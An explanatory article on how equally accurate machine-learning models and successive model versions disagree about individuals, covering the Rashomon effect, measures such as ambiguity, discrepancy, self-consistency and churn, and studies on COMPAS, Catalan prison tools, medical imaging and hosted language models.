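# Arbitrary differences between equally accurate AI models and between model versions

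## How equally good models come to disagree about the same person

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank's classifier uses a few facts about a loan applicant, such as income, savings and years in the current job, to predict whether she will repay or default. Most classifiers first compute a score, say a 63% chance of repayment, and then compare it with a decision threshold to produce an answer. An applicant with that score gets her loan if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 65%.

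Developers use a computer to derive the formula behind the score from records of past borrowers and how each loan turned out. They pick a family of possible formulas, then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers in the formula (its parameters, or weights) until its predictions fit the records well. This procedure is called training, and the resulting formula is called a model. The developers then test the model on records they held back. The share of those records it predicts correctly is its test accuracy, and they usually choose between models using that figure or a similar one.

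Training involves chance at several points. A neural network, a formula with from a handful to many billions of weights, starts with random weights and is trained on the records in a shuffled order. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting number called the random seed. Repeating the training with the same seed under the same conditions produces the same model, while changing the seed produces a slightly different one. Retraining means running the procedure again, typically on fresher data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task, and is a common way to fit a language model (a model that produces text) to a particular job.

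Two models can come out of all this with the same accuracy and still give one person opposite answers.

### Two loan rules with the same number of mistakes

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers that show whether each had a steady job and whether each had savings. Rule A approves everyone with a steady job, and Rule B approves everyone with savings. The table adapts a four-group example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020).

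| Group | Repaid | Defaulted | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings (30 people) | 28 | 2 | approve | approve |
| Job, no savings (20) | 10 | 10 | approve | reject |
| Savings, no job (20) | 10 | 10 | reject | approve |
| Neither (30) | 4 | 26 | reject | reject |
| **Mistakes** | | | **26** | **26** |

Both rules are 74% accurate. Both approve 50 people, 12 of whom default, and turn away 14 who would have repaid. They match on every figure a lender would normally look at, but they make opposite decisions about 40 people. For example, Rule A approves an applicant with a steady job and no savings, and Rule B rejects her. The records don't show which decision is right, because of the twenty people like her, ten repaid and ten did not.

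A more precise goal would help, up to a point. Two other rules also make 26 mistakes. One approves anyone with either a job or savings (22 bad loans, 4 good customers lost), and the other approves only people with both (2 bad loans, 24 good customers lost). A lender who decides that a default costs more than a lost customer can break the tie by picking the stricter rule. But a lender with money for exactly fifty loans must still choose between A and B. Using scores would only postpone the conflict, because a good scoring model would give both middle groups 50%, and someone would still have to turn that into a yes or a no.

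The original example, from Marx and colleagues, is starker because it involves no uncertainty. It has four groups of 25 people, and everyone in a group has the same outcome. In loan terms, people repay if exactly one of the two facts is true of them. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted facts and compares the sum with a threshold, cannot express "exactly one", so the four best linear classifiers each get 25 people wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 people, and every person is approved by at least one of the four and rejected by at least one. A richer family of formulas would solve this problem, but it would not help the lender in the table, who needs another fact about the applicants.

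### The Rashomon effect and where it comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and tell very different stories about it. He used the term for the existence of many different formulas with about the same minimum error. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables from 30, and Breiman illustrated the effect with three five-variable equations whose errors are within 1% of each other, with only one variable repeated among them. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a flowchart of questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate.

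Breiman worried that when three equations fit equally well, we can't tell which variables matter. Marx and colleagues turned to the effect on the people being judged, and gave the name "predictive multiplicity" to the case where good models make conflicting predictions about the same person. Models may rely on different variables and still agree about everyone, which is a problem for a scientist trying to explain the outcome but doesn't affect whether an applicant gets her loan.

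Researchers now call the collection of good models for a task the Rashomon set: all the models whose performance lies within a stated small margin of a reference or best model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives the definition in symbols:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f_0) + \epsilon \}$$

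Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of formulas under consideration, $f_0$ is the reference model, $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the error rate on the test records and $\epsilon$ is the margin. Two yes-or-no facts allow sixteen possible loan rules. With Rule A as the reference and a margin of zero, the Rashomon set contains only the four described above. In practice researchers set the margin above zero. Marx and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a model that does slightly worse on the available data may do better in use, so a tiny difference in error is a poor reason to rule it out.

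*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) attributes the existence of many equally good models to two losses of information. First, the recorded facts do not determine the outcome. Two borrowers may have identical files, yet one loses her job and the other doesn't. More records of the same kind cannot remove this noise, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects noisier data with larger Rashomon sets. The second loss comes from having only a finite sample, and more data does reduce it. Even if outcomes for borrowers with a job and no savings are evenly split overall, a sample of twenty might split eleven to nine in one year's records and nine to eleven in the next, and a model trained on each year's records would follow that year's split.

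Developers make choices that the data don't settle, and Ganesh and colleagues sort these into three kinds. An intentional choice is one a developer makes knowing what it will do, such as picking a simple model so that staff can explain refusals. A conventional choice follows habit, convenience or the lack of an alternative, such as using a neural network because everyone else does. Taking a ready-made model because no other is available also counts as conventional, even if the developer knows its effects. An arbitrary choice is one whose effect developers can't predict without training the model and checking the result. The random seed is the standard example. Ganesh and colleagues add that few real choices belong wholly to one kind, which seems right. For example, a lender may think hard about its threshold and still settle on 60% because it is a round number.

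In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of chance at a time: the starting weights, the order of the records, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer models near the best accuracy, but those models disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the record order or dropout tended to produce many near-best models that mostly agreed. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. The networks were trained on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in lending.

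The same thing happens with language models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times per task, changing only the seed. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, average accuracy was 85% and varied across seeds by about a quarter of a percentage point, but two of the resulting models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. On a task about word meanings, they differed on 21% of the questions, and accuracy varied by nearly 3 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they differed on 28%, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement between equally good models, because accuracy varied by 18 points and some of the models were simply worse. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. Such comparisons are rare for larger models because every fine-tuning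 run is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

Disagreement between good models is therefore a question of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people responsible for them intend. Many models can meet a developer's stated objective, which then gives no basis for choosing among them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a training process underspecified. If it responds only to accuracy on held-back data, it returns an arbitrary member of the set of good models, and anything else the developer wanted is left to luck. A wrong objective, the more familiar failure, should give every training run the same defect. But in tests on medical images, health records and language, D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only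 in details such as the seed behaved differently under new conditions, in ways nobody had chosen. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, regard having so many good models as "mostly magic", since a developer who looks for a simpler or fairer model can often find one without losing accuracy. Written principles for language models leave similar gaps wherever they conflict or fail to cover a case.

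### Between models, between versions and between runs

An applicant may be rejected and then accepted for any of three reasons, and she cannot tell which.

At any given moment, the model a lender uses may disagree about an applicant with other models the lender could just as well have used, most of which nobody ever trained. The applicant never sees this disagreement. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold gives her the same answer every time she submits the same file, but that consistency doesn't show that the choice of model didn't matter.

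People notice when decisions change between versions of a model. If the lender retrains in June and ends up with Rule B in place of Rule A, 40 of the 100 people in the table get a different decision while accuracy stays at 74%. Engineers use the term "churn" for the share of cases that two successive versions decide differently. In this example, the new version belongs to the same Rashomon set as the old one. In other cases, a new version may have better data or a corrected goal, and then some of the reversals are what the update was meant to achieve.

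A hosted language model's name may not identify its exact version, which includes the settings and software around the weights as well as the weights themselves. Most customers never hold the weights and instead send requests to a company's servers under a model's name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind each model ID stay fixed and that updates ship under a new ID, though shorter aliases for some older models point to the most recent snapshot. It also warns that changes to the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally alter behaviour slightly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a name, "chat-latest", that the company regularly points at a new model, as it did on August 6 and October 7. On September 25, a bug fix changed how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handle images under their existing names, and OpenAI advised customers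 who send images to rerun their evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in January 2026 unintentionally lowered one of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings, which the company restored on February 4.

A single model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-support agent that receives the same message in three runs. It asks a clarifying question in one, checks the account in another, and recommends passing the case to a human in the third. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Even at zero, responses from hosted services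 can still vary between runs.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how other customers' traffic can slightly change the probabilities behind an answer. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round numbers, that order can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the changes in probability and found them significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1, so they matter mostly when the choice between tokens is close. Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the random seed helps only if the weights, the input, the sampling method and the numerical environment also stay the same.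 Customers cannot always choose the temperature either, since GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values.

This last kind of variation is easy to mistake for one of the others. If a language model approves a certain applicant in 60% of runs, two independent runs will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Someone who asked last month's version once and this month's version once could easily report a reversal even if the model had not changed. Finding a real difference requires running the same file through each model many times and comparing the approval rates. The models disagree if one approves the applicant in 60 of 100 runs and the other in 20, but a difference between 60 and 58 is probably noise.

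## Measuring disagreement among equally accurate models

A lender or court may happen to use any one of several equally accurate models, and some people's treatment depends on which one. There are several ways to count these people, and the totals can differ widely. For one set of criminal records, they range from 7% to 44% of people, depending on what one counts and how thoroughly one looks for disagreement. Much of the dispute over how serious the problem is comes from comparing figures that measure different things.

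### Four measures on five borrowers

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 60%, and tests three models on five past borrowers. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Borrower | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repaid | 55%, reject | 70%, approve | 65%, approve |
| Ben | repaid | 66%, approve | 52%, reject | 68%, approve |
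| Carla | defaulted | 48%, reject | 57%, reject | 62%, approve |
| Dev | repaid | 90%, approve | 71%, approve | 88%, approve |
| Elif | defaulted | 20%, reject | 15%, reject | 25%, reject |

Model 1 wrongly rejects Ana, Model 2 wrongly rejects Ben, and Model 3 wrongly approves Carla. Each model is therefore 80% accurate, and all three belong to the Rashomon set even with a margin of zero. Model 1 is the reference model, the one the lender would otherwise use.

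Ambiguity is the share of individuals whose prediction changes under at least one model in the Rashomon set. Ana, Ben and Carla would each get a different answer from Model 2 or Model 3 than from Model 1, so the ambiguity is three out of five, or 60%. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that changes when the lender replaces the reference model with a single other model in the set. Switching to Model 2 reverses the decisions about Ana and Ben, and switching to Model 3 reverses those about Ana and Carla. Each switch changes two of the five decisions, so the discrepancy is 40%.

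Marx and colleagues introduced both measures. With $f_0$ for the reference model, $\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)$ for the Rashomon set and $x_i$ for the file of person $i$ out of $n$, they are:

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

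The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they match. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. Ambiguity counts everyone whose decision is reversed by at least one model, even if that model differs from person to person. Discrepancy counts only the reversals produced by the single model that reverses the most decisions. Ambiguity is therefore never smaller than discrepancy, and often no single model reverses every decision that ambiguity counts.

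Discrepancy also has an upper limit. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the number of people they disagree about can't exceed their combined number of mistakes. If the reference model has error rate $e$ and the other model's is at most $e + \epsilon$, the discrepancy is at most $2e + \epsilon$. The five borrowers above reach this limit, with an error rate of 20% and a discrepancy of 40%. The limit is higher when the reference model is less accurate, which is why Marx and colleagues recommend using the best available model as the reference.

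Dev's case shows what yes-or-no answers leave out. Every model approves him, but his score runs from 71% to 90%, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge him quite different amounts. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, define the viable prediction range as the lowest and highest score that any model in the Rashomon set gives a person. With $g(x_i)$ for the score:

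$$V_\epsilon(x_i) = \left[\min_{g\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} g(x_i),\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} g(x_i)\right]$$

Some scores within the range may not come from any good model. In one of their examples, two models give identical yes-or-no answers and perform almost equally well, but one puts an individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to scores by counting a person only when her score changes by at least a chosen amount. With a cut-off of 15 points, ambiguity in the table would count Ana and Dev but not Ben or Carla, whose decisions flip but whose scores change by only 14 points.

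None of these measures distinguishes a person whom one good model in a thousand rejects from a person whom half of them reject. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure that does. Self-consistency is the probability that two models drawn from the same training process or set agree about a given individual. If $B_1$ models out of $B$ answer yes and $B_0$ answer no, the estimate is:

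$$\text{Self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 minus the share of pairs of models that disagree about a person. One model rejects Ana and two approve her, so two of the three pairs disagree and her self-consistency is one third. Ben and Carla also score one third. Dev and Elif each score 1 because all three models agree on them, and the average over all five people is 0.6. With many models, the lowest possible value is close to 0.5, which occurs when the models split evenly. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18, and a single dissenter among a thousand models gives 0.998.

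Self-consistency takes no account of what actually happened to the person. A training process can be perfectly self-consistent about someone and wrong every time.

### Finding the models to compare

The lender in the example had three models, but a real Rashomon set may contain more than anyone could train, so every published figure depends on how the researchers explored the set. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) sort the methods into enumerating the set, sampling from it, and searching it for a model with a particular property.

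Enumeration means listing every good model. It gives exact answers but works only for restricted families of formulas, such as decision trees with few questions.

Sampling usually means training many models with different seeds, settings or subsets of the data, and keeping those that perform almost as well as the best. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) describe this as the only approach that works for any type of model and any dataset. They think it is good enough for the reports on individual cases that they want the EU's AI Act to prompt. However, sampling finds only the disagreement that the training procedure happens to produce.

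One way to measure disagreement is to search directly for models that conflict. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues took each person in turn and used an optimisation program to find the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite answer to the reference model's. If that classifier's error is within the margin, the person counts as affected. To compute discrepancy, the program looks for the classifier that agrees with the reference model on as few people as possible while staying within the margin. Given enough time, the program can also prove that no better answer exists, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

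The measured amount of disagreement depends heavily on the method. Marx and colleagues also tried sampling on one of their datasets, fitting 1,100 linear classifiers with different settings. The sample gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the search gave 44% and 17%. Sampling missed more than three quarters of the affected people, even with this many models of a very simple kind. A high figure from a sample is therefore good evidence that models disagree, but a low figure is poor evidence that they disagree little.

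### The COMPAS figures

The 44% and 17% are the best-known numbers in the field. They come from records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Marx and colleagues used the records of 5,380 people to fit their own linear classifiers, not to test COMPAS. The classifiers predicted rearrest from facts such as age and number of prior offences.

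The reference model was wrong about 33% of people. A model with an error rate one percentage point higher could give conflicting predictions for 17% of people (the discrepancy), and 44% would get a different prediction from at least one model within that margin (the ambiguity). The ceiling described above would have allowed a discrepancy of 66%, so even the model within that margin that disagreed most with the reference model shared most of its mistakes. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

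One case from the paper shows why ambiguity is so much higher than discrepancy. The reference model predicted that one person would be rearrested, but the search found a classifier with the same error rate that predicted the opposite for that person and changed almost no one else's prediction. Ambiguity adds up many small changes like this one, though each may require a different model.

The gap between equally accurate models is wider when they produce scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The table compares the COMPAS result with three from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who counted people whose estimated risk varied by at least 20 percentage points across models.

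| Task | What counts as a conflict | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, COMPAS records (Marx and colleagues) | opposite prediction | 44% | 17% |
| Rearrest, COMPAS records (Watson-Daniels and colleagues) | risk moves 20 points | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Breast cancer (Watson-Daniels and colleagues) | risk moves 20 points | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea (Watson-Daniels and colleagues) | risk moves 20 points | 95.8% | 1.2% |

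In the sleep apnoea data, 95.8% of patients could get a very different risk estimate from some good model, yet no single good model would change the estimate that much for more than about 1.2% of them. Both figures are needed, because the first alone makes the predictions look worthless and the second alone makes the choice of model look unimportant. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found that the results shift considerably with the performance measure used to define a good model, so these percentages mean little without a definition of "equally good".

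### What happens when researchers simply retrain

Searching for equally accurate models that disagree shows how much disagreement is possible, while retraining shows how much developers would get if they ran the same procedure again. Retraining works for neural networks.

In the largest recent study of this kind, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to classify abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They started from networks already trained on ordinary photographs, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on the medical images. Within each group of 50 networks, only those random starting weights differed, which is a very small source of variation. Even so, the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from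 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

Some of the disagreement between these "equally valid" networks probably reflects differences in their accuracy. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points. Lockfisch and colleagues still treated the networks as equals, because the ultrasound test set has only 156 images and the difference could have been due to chance. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 networks in their main experiment were distinguishably worse than the best of their group. But this standard can miss real differences. A second test in the paper compares two networks image by image and is better at detecting differences. For one type of network on CT scans, it distinguished the best network from about 88% of its rivals. Differences in accuracy are less of a concern for the blood cell result, where accuracy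 was about 99% and barely varied.

Lockfisch and colleagues used the other 500 networks to test whether bigger models disagree more. They might, because a more flexible formula can draw more intricate boundaries between cases and so has more ways to fit the same data. The test compared a network of 5.3 million weights with a related one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 10 points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the share with full agreement by about 13. On the other three tasks, size made little difference to accuracy or agreement. Size by itself therefore had little effect on disagreement, which fell where the larger network made fewer mistakes. Both networks were already large for their training data, so the result doesn't rule out more disagreement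 when a developer moves from a simple formula to a flexible one.

Two models with the same error rate can disagree at most twice as often as either is wrong, but Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks should disagree only about as often as either is wrong. The result holds when the networks' pooled scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases they score at 70% turn out positive.

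Fine-tuned language models can disagree less than that. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on yes-or-no reading questions. The models had an error rate of 15% but disagreed on only 5% of the questions, because an average pair gave the same wrong answer to about 12%. All of them started from the same trained language model, which may well have led them to make the same mistakes.

The same paper opens with an illustrative example, rather than a measured result, of two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible on yes-or-no questions at that accuracy, since two models that are each wrong 40% of the time can disagree on at most 80% of cases. In the experiments, average agreement between seeds ranged from 98% on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative to 68% on picking the likelier cause or effect of an event. Accuracy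 on the latter task varied by about 13 points, so some of those models were worse than others. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only about 0.4.

Apicella and colleagues found that the starting weights were the main source of disagreement. On their three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights alone gave results close to those of normal training, in which the record order and dropout also vary. A developer who fixes only the record order therefore removes little of the variation. The pattern was much weaker on images, but those tests also used a different type of network, so the experiment can't show whether the data or the network explains the change.

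Ambiguity was also higher on the harder task. It reached about 50% on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, where the networks were about 86% accurate, and usually stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing, where they were about 93% accurate. On the colour photographs, it levelled off as Apicella and colleagues widened the margin and admitted more models. This suggests that a fairly small group of good networks already shows most of the disagreement that this kind of training produces, though a direct search could still find more.

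### The case that worst-case figures overstate the problem

Singh and Castillo make the strongest recent argument against worrying about disagreement among equally accurate models. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether an inmate will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring rules that add whole-number points for facts such as education and criminal history. They found 78 rules that came within one percentage point of the best error rate and kept error rates similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

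To judge how much the rules disagreed, they first worked out how bad things could have been. Suppose $K$ models classify a group of people, and $r$ of the models are wrong about a particular person. Each wrong model disagrees with each right one, which makes $r(K-r)$ disagreeing pairs. For a given total number of mistakes, the average of this product is greatest when the mistakes are spread over people as evenly as possible. If $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and $d$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, it follows that:

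$$\text{average self-consistency} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - d(1-d)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

For the five borrowers, $K$ is 3 and $\mu$ is 0.6, because the models make three mistakes across five people. The right-hand side is 1 − (1.44 − 0.24)/3 = 0.6, which equals the average found earlier. So the invented table is the worst case for three models of that accuracy, with each mistake falling on a different person. If all three models had been wrong about Ana instead, they would have agreed about everyone.

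Real models were much closer to the second situation. The scoring rules that the search started from were wrong about 35% of the time on releases from 2019, the year held back for testing. At that error rate, the formula guarantees an average self-consistency of only about 0.54 for 78 models, but Singh and Castillo observed 0.91. The points that the rules gave for particular facts varied a lot, but the rules mostly made the same mistakes, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the inmates.

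This is good evidence that accuracy figures alone are a poor guide to how much models disagree in practice. It is weaker evidence that few people are affected. If all the rules agree about nearly 70% of inmates, then at least one rule differs from the rest on the other 30% or so. That share is the pool's ambiguity, and it isn't far below the 44% for COMPAS. The same 78 rules can look reassuring, because two rules agree 91% of the time, or worrying, because nearly a third of inmates could have had a different prediction. All of the 9% disagreement falls within the contested 30%, so two random rules conflict about 30% of the time, on average, for an inmate in that group.

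The true ambiguity may also be higher. Singh and Castillo looked for rules with small gaps between groups, and did not search inmate by inmate for a good rule that would reverse the prediction. They say their agreement figure describes their own training procedure, and leave the person-by-person search for future work. This gap is important given how much the sample of 1,100 classifiers missed on COMPAS.

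Agreement is not always high when researchers measure the typical case, either. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS records, each on a different random resample of the training data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, so the prediction was a coin flip. Cooper and colleagues varied the training data, whereas Singh and Castillo kept it fixed. They also used a more flexible type of model, with no requirement that, for example, progress in rehabilitation lower the risk score, and they did not filter the forests by accuracy. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the two studies, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

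### How correcting for group fairness can add disagreement

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, including similar error rates across groups, may have increased agreement among the rules by excluding many alternatives. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that fairness requirements can also reduce agreement between models.

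Group fairness means that a model performs comparably for different groups, for example by wrongly rejecting the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Developers often train a model first and then apply a correction that reduces the gap. Long and colleagues give a small example of how this correction can make decisions arbitrary. Each person has a single score, and the developer chooses only the threshold. A threshold of 0 is more accurate than any other, so choosing it is not arbitrary. But at 0 the gap between two groups' error rates is 0.15, and the developer will accept at most 0.10. Moving the threshold far enough in either direction brings the gap within that limit, and the best acceptable threshold on one side is exactly as accurate as the best one on the other. The developer now has two equally accurate models that give opposite decisions to people whose scores lie between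 the two thresholds.

Adding a fairness requirement can create more choice. If it excludes the most accurate model, several second-best models may tie as the most accurate of those that remain. Both new thresholds were available before the requirement, but they were less accurate than a threshold of 0 and so didn't count as equally good.

Long and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. They trained random forests to predict the performance of American high-school students, changing only the seed, and found that the forests mostly agreed. After a fairness correction, predictions were still consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. On Brazilian college entrance exams, corrections cut the fairness gap from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But two of the corrections made scores more stable across seeds for half of the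 students and much less stable for the other half, which the fairness and accuracy figures don't show.

The strictness of the correction had little effect on the amount of disagreement, but the choice of method had a large one. A third correction produced models that agreed on about 90% of the students, a level that Long and colleagues did not consider a cause for concern. Their experiments therefore show that the two usual measures, accuracy and the gap between groups, can't reveal whether a fairness correction has made predictions less consistent, but not that every correction must do so. In principle, ten models could each be wrong about 10% of every group and still disagree about every person, provided that no two models were wrong about the same person.

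Adding a fairness criterion doesn't reliably settle the choice of model either. When Marx and colleagues used one to break ties on the COMPAS records, they found 102 models that were nearly as good by that criterion too.

### Who is in the contested region

The right measure depends on who is using it. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether an equally accurate model would have accepted her needs a search for such a model in her own case. Ambiguity aggregates the results of these searches across people. A lender about to replace its model needs a comparison with the actual replacement, and discrepancy shows how large the change could be. Someone who wants to know how much a decision depended on chance in training needs self-consistency. Averages can mislead because most people may face no uncertainty while a minority face a great deal.

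That minority tends to be close to the decision threshold. In the Catalan study, the rules disagreed mainly about inmates whose scores were near the cut-off, and almost never about the rest. In the breast cancer data, for every patient whose estimated risk was between 45% and 55%, another good model could give an estimate at least 20 points higher or lower. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that these disagreements can't be dismissed as close calls, because how much a shift in risk matters depends on where doctors or judges draw the line. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, a patient at 50% isn't a close call, but a drop of more than 30 points would still leave her untreated.

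Unusual people are also more likely to receive conflicting estimates. In artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that outliers were prone to conflicting estimates if they lay near the boundary between the two outcomes, and much less so if they lay far from it. In real data, fewer than 10% of the people who shared their recorded facts with more than twenty others had ambiguous estimates. The training data contains plenty of evidence about common types of applicant and very little about rare ones, so equally accurate models can differ more in their estimates for rare applicants. The same reasoning applies to a small group whose facts relate to the outcome differently from the majority's. In the artificial data, such a group had much higher ambiguity when the majority outnumbered it ten to one.

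It is harder to say which real groups are most affected. Marx and colleagues found that, in predicting violent crime from COMPAS records, model choice affected 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, predicting any rearrest, reported figures of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Cooper and colleagues found practically no difference by race in the self-consistency of their forests on COMPAS. The studies used different outcomes, types of model and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a claim that arbitrariness falls mainly on one group needs to specify all three.

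Some people with a serious complaint are outside the contested region. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that their networks consistently got wrong. Those patients' predictions are stable by every measure in this section, and comparing more networks of the same kind would not reveal the error.

The set of cases on which models disagree can also change when its size barely does. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced the smaller network with the larger one on chest X-rays, average accuracy changed by 0.2 points and overall agreement by a similar amount. Yet about 5% of the cases switched between full agreement and some disagreement, including some that the smaller networks had all classified correctly.

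## Measuring what changes when a model is updated

When a lender replaces last year's model with this year's, it can run both on the same cases and count the cases where their results differ. It could never compare all the equally accurate models it might have chosen.

Churn is the share of decisions that change. If the lender also knows the right answers, it can sort the changed cases into negative and positive flips. A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The terms refer to correctness, not to the applicant's interests, so a flip is positive if the new version rejects someone the old version approved who went on to default.

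Researchers also use the word "churn" in other ways. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) applies it to differences between two runs of the same training procedure, with no update involved. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) uses it only for new errors on cases that the previous version got right (negative flips).

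### How churn and accuracy are related

When a model that predicts whether someone will repay is updated, each case falls into one of four groups: both versions are right, both are wrong, only the old one is right (a negative flip), or only the new one is right (a positive flip). Let $N$ be the share of cases that are negative flips and $P$ the share that are positive flips. The old version's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus $N$, and the new version's is that same share plus $P$. The gain in accuracy, $G$, is therefore $P - N$.

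A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two versions that are both wrong agree with each other, just as two that are both right do. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Churn, $C$, is therefore the sum of the two kinds of flip:

$$C = P + N \qquad\qquad G = P - N$$

Solving for the flips gives:

$$P = \frac{C+G}{2} \qquad\qquad N = \frac{C-G}{2}$$

If a question has more than two possible answers, the equation for the gain still holds, but churn can be larger than $P + N$ because the two versions may give different wrong answers.

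*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy whose replacement has 91%. That one-point gain can occur with very different amounts of churn.

| Churn | Positive flips | Negative flips | New version right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 11% | 6% | 5% | 55% |
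| 19% | 10% | 9% | 53% |

In every hundred cases, the new version at best keeps every correct decision and fixes one mistake. At worst, it fixes all ten of the old version's mistakes and makes nine new ones, so churn can't exceed 19%.

The last column equals $\frac{1}{2}(1 + G/C)$. When the two versions are equally accurate, $G$ is zero and each version is right in exactly half of the disagreements, however many there are. The lender that moved from Rule A to Rule B reversed 40 of 100 decisions, correcting 20 mistakes and introducing 20 others.

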